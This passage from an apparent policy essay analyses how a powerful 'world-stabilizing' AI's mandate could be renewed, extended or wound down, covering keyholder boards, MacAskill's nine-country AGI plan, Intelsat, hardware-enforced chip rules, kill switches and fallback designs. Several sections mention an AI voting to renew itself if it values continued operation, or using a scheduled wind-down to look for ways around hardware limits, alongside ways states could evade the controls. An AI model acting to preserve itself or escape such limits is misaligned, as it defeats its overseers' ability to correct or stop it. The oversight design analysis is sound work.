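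A single government would gain more, since the AI would put it above all its rivals and foreigners couldn't vote it out. Its own citizens could, but the head of government might both use the AI and decide whether to renew it, as American presidents use emergency powers and decide whether to renew the emergency.

The United Nations has the best claim to represent everyone. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition of democracies, partly because they doubt that the United States would hand so much power to a global body. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a democratic coalition.

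Voting rules are another difficulty. If each country had one vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times an American's voting power. A country could take over under one vote per person by growing its population, which might grow very fast if digital minds counted as citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want each country to have a fixed, weighted share of the votes, though they admit that fixed shares could become badly out of date.

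They also argue that the biggest improvement comes from ending one-person rule. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world adds only about one more. This makes sense if representation is meant to bring in a wide range of moral views. It is less convincing if representation is also meant to protect people, because those outside a coalition have no vote in it, whether it includes one government or nine.

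Randomly chosen citizens would have the least reason to renew an AI forever. Ireland asked a panel of 99 such citizens to consider its abortion law before the country voted to change it in 2018. A fresh panel for every renewal would owe nothing to the AI, so its chance of refusing wouldn't shrink as the AI enriched its supporters. But a small panel's decisions would depend heavily on who happened to be picked. If 60% of the public wanted to renew, a random panel of nine that needed six votes to renew would do so about 48% of the time. A panel of 99 with the same two-thirds rule would renew about 10% of the time, which better reflects public support below two thirds.

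Each new panel would also need a new key, because refreshing the shares would leave the old panel's key valid. Whoever installed the new key could secretly give its shares to someone else. The organisers would choose what evidence the citizens saw, and officials who ran every panel for fifty years might end up with more influence over renewals than any of the citizens.

An AI that could renew its own authority would effectively have no end date. Giving it only one of nine keys would be less extreme, but it would always vote for renewal if it valued staying in operation. It could also gain power without a key. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a superintelligent system that is close to an expiring world-stabilizing AI. It has a limited task, and human institutions can override it and must periodically reauthorize it. Rost expects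 legislatures to voluntarily give it more tasks as they see how well it performs. Each expansion would have proper democratic approval, but together they would leave human institutions with much less to do.

### MacAskill's nine-country project

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, describes in unusual detail how a coalition might share control. His plan is for building AGI, and later superintelligence, rather than for running a world-stabilizing AI. But the coalition's members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, so the project's AI could end up with no serious competitor.

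It would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance to chip production, to make China more likely to join as an ordinary member. He doesn't propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. The founders have about 9% of the world's population, and he concedes that the list is unjust to most of the rest.

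Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks it would be worth it because a project with a long lead would have time to slow down at the most dangerous moments.

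Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would be "in good standing". They would receive part of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. Unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders. The leaders of all nine founding countries would also have kill switches for the data centres.

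Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership of the project, and other owners would have no vote. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. A simple majority would settle most questions, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, including which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to deploy it and whether to amend the treaty.

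The arrangement would be temporary. The members would have to agree on a definitive one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had been developed.

MacAskill says he is almost certainly wrong about the specifics and wrote them down to make the idea easier to criticize. His doubts have since grown. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the plan posted on a discussion forum, he explains that he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment and that AI will speed up its own progress only modestly.

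### Counting the votes and the keys

Unlocking the weights would take two thirds of the nine founders, which is six, the same number as on the six-of-nine board. Any four founders could keep the weights locked, so the four chip-making countries could do it together, with none to spare. The five intelligence partners would need one more founder to unlock the weights. The United States would hold one of the nine parts, and six of the other founders could unlock the weights without it.

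The United States would be far stronger in votes. With 52%, it could pass every ordinary decision alone and block any decision that needed two thirds, since everyone else together would have 48%. The nine founders would have 67%, just above the 66.7% required. If the eight founders other than the United States held equal shares of a little under 2% each, losing any one of them would lower the total to about 65%, and the remaining founders would need votes from other members.

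In MacAskill's summary, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but in his draft treaty they need only the two-thirds vote. Under the treaty version, if a large country such as China bought 15 of the 23 percentage points on sale, it and the United States would together have 67% of the votes and could rewrite the treaty against the wishes of the other eight founders. Under the summary's version, they would still need the agreement of five of those eight.

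The shares without votes could cause a worse problem. MacAskill writes that the United States would have 52% of the votes, so he presumably includes the shares that companies own and can't vote in the total. Suppose a final treaty counted only shares that carried votes, and companies bought the entire 23%. The United States would then have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and under the draft treaty it could make every major decision alone. It would also have 67.5% on the first day if the treaty counted only shares the project had already issued. A clause requiring six founders to agree would prevent the United States from deciding alone, however the votes were counted.

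The draft also leaves open who decides whether a deployed AI keeps running. Its list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, but not whether to keep it running. Unless the members read "deploy" broadly, continuing to run a model would be an ordinary decision, which the United States could make alone.

### After the weights are unlocked

Holding parts of the encrypted weights protects the founders only until the weights are first unlocked. To run the model, a data centre must have the weights in usable form on its chips, and whoever controls the building could then try to copy them. A threshold signature scheme can produce a signature without any computer ever assembling the key, but there is no comparably practical way to run a huge AI model while its weights stay split among nine countries.

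Suppose six founders unlock the weights and the AI starts work in data centres across the United States and the other eight countries. A year later, four of them conclude that it has become dangerous. They can refuse to unlock the next version, but the copies already running don't need unlocking again. If the American government disagreed with the four, it could post soldiers outside its half of the data centres and keep the AI running there. The Fable 5 order showed how quickly a host government can control who uses an AI on its territory. It covered citizens of allied countries as well as rival ones.

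MacAskill anticipated such a seizure and proposed the kill switches to counter it. But Germany could use a kill switch in Nevada only if the United States hadn't disconnected it. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* says in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches. It offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned the half of the chips on its soil, it would still have a working AI after the other founders destroyed theirs.

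If every founder's switch worked independently, any one country could end the project, so each would have the same leverage as an EU government that can block a sanctions renewal. Each additional switch would also raise the risk of an accidental shutdown. If each of nine leaders had a 2% chance per year of shutting the AI down by mistake (an invented figure), it would happen about once every six years.

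Licences that need regular renewal would suit the founders better than a one-time unlocking. If every chip stopped at the end of each month unless six founders had signed a new licence, any four could end the AI's operation by not signing, but a single founder couldn't. The host country would still have the chips and could try to alter them, but it would need to succeed before the current licence ran out.

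### Intelsat

MacAskill models his plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under an interim arrangement, and the agreement that replaced it reduced the leading country's power. That makes Intelsat a rare hopeful example for anyone designing a temporary authority.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how this happened. The interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, because votes depended on expected use and Americans made the most international telephone calls. New members would dilute that share, but never below 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, such as decisions on budgets and launches, the extra requirement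 fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but couldn't block them if those three sided with the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

Negotiations for a definitive agreement began in 1969, and the agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the satellites, had handed that job to Intelsat by 1979.

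The United States had agreed in 1964 to renegotiate because it wanted a deal quickly. It was losing the space race to the Soviet Union but was ahead in communications satellites. It also wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T, which was planning a system that would mainly have served rich countries. The American government gave up later influence to control the early decisions, which mattered most to it, especially the choice of satellites that stay above one point on the Earth and work with cheaper ground stations. Its negotiators still tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

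The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. They accepted a weak position in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would let them bargain from a stronger one later.

If AGI speeds up AI research, the host country's lead could instead be much larger five years after it signs the treaty. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade away its later influence. The stakes also differ, because a country that controls AGI might be able to use it to disarm the other members, which no country could do with a majority of the votes in a satellite company.

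The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes irreplaceable machines for chip factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips. But these allies' leverage would weaken once the United States had enough chips or could make its own. Allies who want a guarantee that they can renegotiate would do better to get it before then.

MacAskill doesn't say what would happen if the members missed their deadline for a definitive arrangement. If the interim rules simply continued, the United States would keep its 52% and could block any amendment, so it would have little reason to accept less. This would be a milder form of the reverse veto. The treaty could instead cut the American share automatically on the deadline, for example to 40%, so that the United States would lose part of its share by delaying.

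### What if the leaders fail together?

The case for dividing control among countries is that one bad leader can't misuse the AI alone. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate this in a footnote with a very simple model, in which the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If n leaders would have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all of them would want to is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four leaders.

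The formula applies to four particular leaders. If a project had nine members and any four were enough, there would be 126 groups of four, and the chance that at least four leaders had authoritarian impulses would be 8.6%. If any six of the nine were required, the chance would be 0.3%, compared with 0.0064% for six particular leaders. These are the chances at a single moment, and over ten complete changes of leadership the 0.3% would rise to about 3%.

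A more serious weakness is that the formula treats the leaders as independent. Suppose there is some chance that either all of them have authoritarian impulses or none do, and that otherwise they are independent. Each leader's overall risk is still 20%.

| Leaders who must all agree | Always independent | 10% chance of moving together | 50% chance of moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
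| 2 | 4% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

If the leaders are always independent, each additional one cuts the project's risk by a factor of five. If there is even a 10% chance that they move together, the risk never falls below 2%, and adding leaders beyond the fourth barely reduces it. A coalition of four independent countries would be safer than one of nine that usually followed the same country.

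Leaders might act together because their countries are allied. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the places that design or make AI chips outside the United States and China as "client states kept on very short leashes". That exaggerates, but most of the other eight founders do rely on American military protection. Suppose an American president wanted sole control and needed five of the eight to go along. If each had an even chance of giving in under pressure, at least five would do so 36% of the time. With a 20% chance of such a president, the overall risk would be about 7%, even if none of the allied leaders had authoritarian impulses.

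The allies could also put pressure on the United States. MacAskill lists threats they could make to get it to join, including withholding chip-making equipment and stopping their citizens from working on American AI. They could also threaten to build their own AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that middle-ranking "bridge powers" develop frontier AI together, citing the European aircraft maker Airbus as a precedent. A keyholder with its own capable AI would have less to fear from refusing. It would also be better able to judge the AI it was supposed to renew, though a world-stabilizing AI might have orders to stop this kind of project.

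Nine leaders who don't trust one another could still make the same mistake if they all took advice from the same AI. Suppose each asks the AI whether its mandate should continue, and it exaggerates the danger of a lapse. Even if no leader is corrupt, their nine votes contain hardly more independent judgement than one, because they all heard the same exaggeration.

Rost makes a more general version of this argument. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to justify its decisions to a legislature, which can influence who runs it. When one of these checks is weak, the others still work, but they all depend on people being able to judge whether the bank is doing its job. If an AI were so far beyond its overseers that they couldn't judge its work, all the checks would fail at once, because the overseers would learn little from its explanations and wouldn't know when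 to punish or replace it. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to tasks whose results people can assess. Keeping the peace partly qualifies because anyone can see a war, though people can't observe a catastrophe that the AI says it prevented.

Political movements can also connect countries. One reader replied to MacAskill and Hadshar that people often have more in common with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. If national elections became contests over control of the AI, the same movement could win in several member countries at once, giving the coalition what the reader called a "single point of failure".

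The most independent keyholders would be countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China, since neither would be likely to help the other become a world dictator. But a rival is also the most likely to benefit from a lapse, so it could demand the most in return for its signature. Choosing keyholders who are unlikely to conspire therefore makes hold-up more likely. Close allies would renew more smoothly, but one powerful ally might control all their votes.

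### Plan A: many AIs instead of one

MacAskill would concentrate AI in one project and divide control of it. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to avoid a single dominant AI. Its alternative is a long scenario called Plan A, which *AI 2040* announced as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

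Kokotajlo explained the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. The two governments would ban very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Companies would have to publish how they train their frontier models. Other companies and countries could then catch up, until many had AI of similar ability. Each government would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI that outperforms top human experts, and they could extend the pause while alignment remained unsolved.

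There would then be several powerful AIs, so no single board could decide the fate of them all. Kokotajlo doesn't think spreading AI around is enough, because a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still form an oligarchy. So he also wants companies to publish their training methods, which would let outsiders look for hidden loyalties. He doubts that even this would stop a determined president.

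Plan A still gives each country a form of renewal authority over the other's hardware. New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If either country stopped sending codes, the other's new data centres would shut down. Because someone might find a way around the codes, Kokotajlo also suggests a cruder safeguard, in which the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could get the other's new data centres seized or destroyed without bombing its rival's territory. MacAskill's plan has no such protection for the half of its data centres that would be in the United States.

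The bargaining model gives some reason to think this would limit hold-up. A country that withheld its codes would expect to lose its own new data centres in return. If both countries would lose about the same amount, neither could demand much in exchange for continuing to provide codes. But if one country came to depend on its new data centres much less than the other did, it could demand more. Older data centres would keep running whether or not codes were withheld.

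Plan A puts the chance of governments adopting something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parts of the plan that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would be most likely to reject. Intelsat's history gives this objection some support, because the United States accepted a smaller role there only after it had controlled the early decisions. Under Plan A, it would begin giving up its lead at the start. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and inviting China to do the same.

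Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A gives the two countries no procedure for resolving disputes short of destroying each other's data centres. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards an AI that can keep learning on the job, and governments disagree about whether to allow it. The critique argues that countries would want to know in advance how to resolve such a dispute.

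## What should happen when the keyholders cannot agree?

Keyholders may miss a renewal date because some want the AI to stop, or because they all want it to continue but can't agree on its new terms. If their only options are a new mandate or a lapse, either disagreement stops the AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a third option for AI chips, in which extending the old rules temporarily takes fewer signatures than adopting new ones. This is the most detailed published design for expiry and extension, but if a world-stabilizing AI used it, the AI's supporters could keep it in power indefinitely by extending the old rules repeatedly.

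### Chips that enforce signed rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way for countries to check and limit how they all use AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can inspect everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. If someone tries to break in, the enclosure wipes the secret keys inside and may also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.

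The guarantee processor can report on the chip's work. For example, it can prove that nobody used the chip to train a model above a certain size, without revealing anything else about the model. It can also enforce rules by blocking such a training run. The rules are part of the processor's firmware, its built-in software. The processor accepts new firmware only with the right signatures, and the designers can give signing power to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

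Nobody has built a system that works this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. It gives the lowest rating, "speculative", to requiring cryptographic approval from several parties for a training run, because no prototype exists. Its open questions include what to do when a signatory doesn't respond. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take roughly four to eight years to replace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

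### Changing the rules and extending them

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of approvers controls the firmware. Each approver is a major state or a bloc of states, which smaller countries could also form. All the approvers must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the firmware has an expiry date, perhaps three months away, tracked by a clock on the device. If the approvers can't agree on a new version in time, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one. If they do neither, the chips lock down.

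Every approver must agree to a change because a majority could otherwise use new rules against one country. For example, the majority could slow down the type of chip or AI model that the country relies on, to make it share its technology. A major state that accepted majority voting would therefore want enough votes to block changes alone. If a change takes k of n votes, the state needs n − k + 1 of them. Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few. But under unanimity, the rules can never be stricter than the least worried approver will accept.

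Expiry dates make chip owners install new rules, since owners who disliked a rule could otherwise keep the old firmware forever. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, so that programmers could fix bugs quickly, and that later versions might last longer. Until a version expires, owners can put off installing its replacement. Very short lifetimes would prevent such delays but burden everyone with constant updates.

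Requiring unanimity would be dangerous if the rules expired and there were no way to extend them. Any approver could refuse to sign until the others met its demands, and if they didn't, every flexHEG chip in the world would stop. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be particularly dangerous if an approver had secretly found a way around the limits on its own chips. By refusing every update, it could shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Like the keyholder in the bargaining example who profits from a lapse, it could therefore demand the most.

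Allowing an extension solves only half of this problem. A majority could keep the honest countries' chips running, but the cheating state would still be free of the rules. It could also veto the update that fixed the flaw it was exploiting. Aarne and Petrie think fear of this outcome might be enough to keep major states from accepting binding rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures. A majority might then be allowed to approve security fixes, but the approvers would have to agree on what counts as one, and a majority could try to pass off a new rule as a security fix.

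### Secret extensions

An easy extension also creates a new way to cheat. Suppose all the approvers sign stricter rules after learning of a new danger. One of them then quietly signs an extension of the old version and keeps using it in some of its data centres. The signature is genuine, and chips running on the extension cannot detect that a newer version exists.

Aarne and Petrie offer remedies that designers could combine. An extension could require more signatures, so that a cheat needs accomplices. Chips could also prove to outsiders which version they are running, and owners could be prevented from going back to an earlier one. A state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit when it had smuggled them to a secret data centre.

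The third remedy is to prevent conflicting signatures. Each approver would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or timestamp on everything it signed and keep a record so that nobody could use it to sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The remedy works only if the approver has no other copy of the key, which is hard to establish. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can prove that an approver signed an update by producing the signature, but proving it didn't sign one would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key.

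A renewal board could face the same kind of cheating. All nine keyholders might agree to narrow the AI's mandate after some have secretly given its operators an extension of the broader mandate. Signing devices with serial numbers would help, but they would make vote-buying harder to detect, because a keyholder whose device never reveals the key can't pass the test described earlier of proving that they know it.

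### How many should it take to extend?

Aarne and Petrie consider a case with only three approvers, each a major state or bloc. The table compares the possible rules for an extension. Under each of them, a change to the rules needs all three signatures.

| Blocs needed to extend | Who can keep the old rules going | Who can block an extension | Who could extend in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any bloc alone | Only all three together | Any bloc alone |
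| Two | Any two blocs | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| Three | Only all three together | Any bloc alone | Nobody, because all three would have to sign |

The number of blocs needed to extend the rules and the number needed to block an extension add up to four, so requiring more signatures lets fewer blocs hold up an extension to extract concessions. If two blocs must sign, two can refuse together until the third meets their demands. If all three must sign, any one of them can block it, so the option to extend gives no protection against a bloc that refuses to sign anything.

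Aarne and Petrie favour something like the first row for a related mechanism, in which a chip needs a government licence to operate. If a licence from any one of several major states were enough, nobody could lose the use of their chips unless all of those states agreed.

They also consider keeping the veto. If developing more powerful AI could endanger everyone, perhaps it should go ahead only while all the major powers consent. A veto would be more practical if AI research and everyday use ran on separate chips, because it could then stop the research without disabling critical systems. Some people might even want a minority to be able to withhold consent until the others agree to stricter safety rules or a fairer division of AI's benefits.

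### Applying the design to a world-stabilizing AI

Extending a world-stabilizing AI's mandate would prolong an AI's power over people. That is nearly the opposite of extending the rules on a flexHEG chip, which keeps limits on AI in force and lets people go on using their computers.

Aarne and Petrie set no limit on the number of extensions, so a majority could keep extending the same firmware for decades, three months at a time. That might be tolerable for chips, although the rules would fit the technology less and less well. But if a majority can always extend an AI's mandate, the end date restrains the AI only when the majority is willing to let the mandate expire.

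If a mandate can be extended any number of times, the number of signatures needed for an extension determines how many keyholders it takes to stop the AI. Suppose that six of nine keyholders must sign to renew a mandate for ten years, but any five can extend the existing one for three months. Four keyholders can still block the renewal, but that no longer stops the AI, because the other five can extend the mandate forty times in a row, for another ten years. If an extension needed only three signatures, seven keyholders would have to refuse before the AI stopped.

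The case for easy extensions is much stronger when nobody is refusing. In the earlier threshold example, each keyholder had a 10% chance of being unavailable and a separate 10% chance of being captured. Under those assumptions, letting five of the nine extend the mandate would cut the risk of an accidental lapse from 0.8% to 0.09%. It would also raise the chance that an attacker controlled enough keyholders to keep the AI running from 0.006% to 0.09%. But five captured keyholders could give the attacker only three months at a time, provided they couldn't sign several extensions in advance.

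An extension should also change only the end date. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can change who approves future updates and how many signatures they need. If five keyholders could make such changes during an emergency extension, they could replace the other four. The AI's hardware should therefore accept an extension only if the scope of the mandate and the list of keyholders stay the same.

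The EU went further than making extensions easy when it stopped voting every six months on whether to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen. The European Commission must now review the freeze every year, starting by 31 December 2026, but the review doesn't end the freeze by itself. Kreilinger explains that ending it takes both a Commission proposal and a qualified majority, so governments with enough votes still have to wait for the Commission to act.

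The Russian central bank has challenged the measure in the EU's courts, as Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reported. Keyholders who had lost the power to refuse might also go to court. A bank holding the frozen assets would probably release them if the judges ordered it to, but a ruling against a world-stabilizing AI would have no effect unless the AI or its operators obeyed.

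### What automatic extensions do to bargaining

American politicians have argued since the 1980s about whether to extend government funding automatically. Congress sets the budgets of many government agencies every year. If it hasn't approved new funding or a temporary extension by 1 October, those agencies have to stop most work that doesn't protect life or property. Under an automatic continuing resolution, they would keep receiving money at roughly the previous year's level.

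The Congressional Research Service's *Automatic Continuing Resolutions* (2015) collects the arguments for and against automatically extending existing funding when no new budget passes. Supporters hope to end the threats that precede each deadline. The House Appropriations Committee complained around the turn of the century that Congress and the president had both used the prospect of a shutdown to "extort concessions" from each other. But the committee opposed an automatic extension, because people who liked the existing budget could then get their way by blocking every new one.

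Kogan and Berger (2026), in *An Automatic Continuing Resolution Is Not a Good Solution for Government Shutdowns*, made the same objection to a recent Senate bill that would automatically extend funding for 14 days at a time until Congress and the president agreed on a budget. To press Congress for a deal, the bill would restrict members' paid travel and most other congressional business. But the president would face no such pressure, and could veto one budget after another without causing a shutdown. The bill would also let the president withhold money from some programmes in the meantime.

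Kogan and Berger's think tank, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, has another reason to object, since it opposes the spending cuts that a long freeze would bring. But the bargaining argument applies whether people want to spend more or less. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, too, people demand more when they like the fallback. If a world-stabilizing AI's mandate renewed automatically, its operators would have little reason to accept a narrower one, and keyholders who wanted stricter oversight would have nothing to bargain with.

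A harsh fallback can encourage people to settle. Until 1980, US federal agencies mostly kept working when their funding ran out and postponed only inessential spending. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti issued two legal opinions that required them to shut down instead. Six of the seven longest funding gaps between fiscal years 1977 and 2013 came before fiscal year 1981. The Congressional Research Service suggests that later gaps became rarer and shorter partly because they did more damage. If that is right, making lapses less painful may make them more common. But Kogan and Berger report that shutdowns have recently become more frequent and longer, so a harsh fallback doesn't guarantee an agreement.

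### Comparing the fallbacks

The choice of fallback for a world-stabilizing AI affects how safe the world is after a lapse and how much keyholders can demand before one. A short bridging extension only postpones a lapse, but it belongs in the comparison because a board could use it instead of a fallback.

| If there is no renewal | Danger that remains | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | The world loses its protection at once | Keyholders who fear a lapse least |
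| Reduced mode | The AI keeps some power, and its protection may be too weak | Anyone who would be content with the reduced mode |
| Staged wind-down | Protection fades on a schedule that rivals can plan around | Keyholders who can best endure the later stages |
| Short bridging extension | The AI keeps full power without a full renewal | Supporters of the existing mandate, if they can repeat it |

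#### Full shutdown

Complete shutdown is the most reliable way to stop an AI on known chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, treats shutdown as the last resort when inspectors can't be sure what chips are doing. If all the chips are in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to each building from a single point, but this wouldn't stop a copy of the AI on hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if dangerous AI came to need far fewer chips, inspectors could still control declared data centres, but finding small secret ones would become intractable.

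The shutdown would also leave other people free to build dangerous AI. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger, "compute overhang", for agreements that monitor chips without restricting them. If such an agreement collapsed, countries could immediately use the huge numbers of chips they already had for projects it had forbidden.

Their model of a race between two states gives some idea of when this would happen. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to break the agreement otherwise wins with probability p, then racing is worthwhile when

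W × (1 − d) × p > 1.

For W = 1.5 and d = 10%, a state gains by racing only if it has more than about a 74% chance of winning. Suppose a world-stabilizing AI would detect a secret project quickly enough to keep that chance at 55%. Racing is then worth 0.74, while keeping the agreement is worth 1. If the AI shuts down, nobody is watching, and the chance rises to 80%, racing is worth 1.08. These two chances are invented, but they illustrate how a lapse could start a race between states that had both been content not to race.

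The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning (W). If W is 2 and the risk of catastrophe is still 10%, a 56% chance of winning is enough to make racing worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to other humans than suffer a catastrophe, which could make racing more tempting than it is in the model.

#### Reduced mode

An AI that could no longer act on its own might still watch for secret projects and report them to governments, and that might be enough to discourage a race. This reduced mode would protect the function people most need, much as Congress passed a law to keep paying the armed forces when it let part of the government shut down in October 2013.

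Engineers know more about slowing an AI down than about limiting what it does. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which chips fall to 1% of normal performance when their licence expires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) tests a more adjustable method, which limits a simulated Nvidia A100 chip's use of its own memory. Cutting the chip's main cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a prompt by up to 80% but had almost no effect on how fast the model wrote its answer. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly slowed the writing but barely affected the reading, so slowing both stages would take both limits.

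Ma and colleagues point out that a throttled AI must either take longer to give answers of the same quality or switch to a weaker model. If an AI ran at a fifth of its normal speed, its operators could make up much of the loss by using five times as many chips, and at 1% they would need about a hundred times as many. A speed limit would therefore work only if the number of chips were also limited.

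Petrie and colleagues suggest that when the chips' firmware or licence expired, they could fall back to a "baseline ruleset". This would allow only tasks that authorities had approved in advance and anything run on a small enough group of chips. One approved task could be running a particular model with particular safeguards. For a world-stabilizing AI, this could be a weaker model that only monitored data centres.

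Nobody could reliably force owners to install corrections to the baseline, so a flaw discovered later might never be fixed. People might also learn how dangerous an approved model was only long after approving it. The right level of restriction would also be hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous baseline would leave little control over the chips, while a very strict one would hardly differ from a shutdown.

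A comfortable reduced mode would weaken hold-up, because nobody would concede much to avoid it. Aarne and Petrie expect that a good enough baseline for chips could make extensions unnecessary. But a world-stabilizing AI's reduced mode would need its own end date. Otherwise the AI would keep its remaining powers forever without a vote, and even an AI limited to monitoring would have access to many secrets.

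#### Staged wind-down

Hardware that can slow an AI gradually could also wind it down in stages. The AI might run at full speed until its mandate ended, then at half speed for six months and a tenth of full speed for another six, while human agencies took over its work. Each reduction would have to happen automatically unless the hardware received a valid renewal. Petrie and colleagues explain that operators could block an order to slow down, because they control what information reaches the chips.

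In the bargaining example, replacing an abrupt shutdown with an orderly wind-down cut the amount a keyholder could demand for signing from 25 to 2.5. This assumed that both sides would lose little during the wind-down. If no agency could take over from the AI, the later stages of the wind-down would be nearly as dangerous as a shutdown. A keyholder who expected to cope with them better than everyone else could then refuse to sign and wait for better offers.

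A rival could also use the published schedule to begin a forbidden project when the AI was at its weakest. The AI itself would run for a year knowing that it was going to be switched off. If it wanted to keep running, it might use that time to look for a way around the hardware limits. A faster wind-down would give it less time to escape, but would also give human agencies less time to prepare.

#### Short bridging extension

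A short extension helps when a keyholder is ill, a key share is lost or the renewal text needs another week. The EU used one in September 2026, when its governments gave themselves seven more days to negotiate over sanctions on listed Russians. The extension didn't remove the threat of a veto, since any government could have blocked it too. It passed because none of them wanted the sanctions to lapse that day.

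If a bridging extension needs approval from fewer keyholders than a renewal does, one extension gives the board time to agree, but repeated extensions amount to a renewal that the board never approved. Capping the number of extensions would prevent this, but a board that still disagreed at the cap would face the same choice of fallbacks.

Holding the renewal vote earlier would give the board extra time without extending the mandate. Petrie and colleagues similarly propose that states that voluntarily limit their own chips renew their commitments some time before the old ones expire, so that the others have warning if one is about to pull out. If a board voted two years before its AI's mandate ended, a refusal would leave two years to negotiate, investigate the AI or build up the agencies that would have to replace it. But keyholders who wanted a concession could still hold back their signatures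 until the last day, unless the rules made the early vote final.

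## What can the public verify about a renewal?

Nine keyholders could renew a world-stabilizing AI's mandate in private and then announce the result. Everyone else would have to trust that announcement unless the designers had provided a way to check it. The table lists five things an outsider would want to know and how far cryptography can verify each one.

| What to check | What cryptography can show | What people would have to inspect |
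|---|---|---|
| A renewal took place | The signature matches the board's public key | Whether the AI's hardware uses the same public key |
| Who signed | Which keys signed, if the signatures are accountable | Who controlled each key, and whether anyone paid or threatened them |
| The term and scope | The exact text that the keyholders signed | Whether the AI stays within it |
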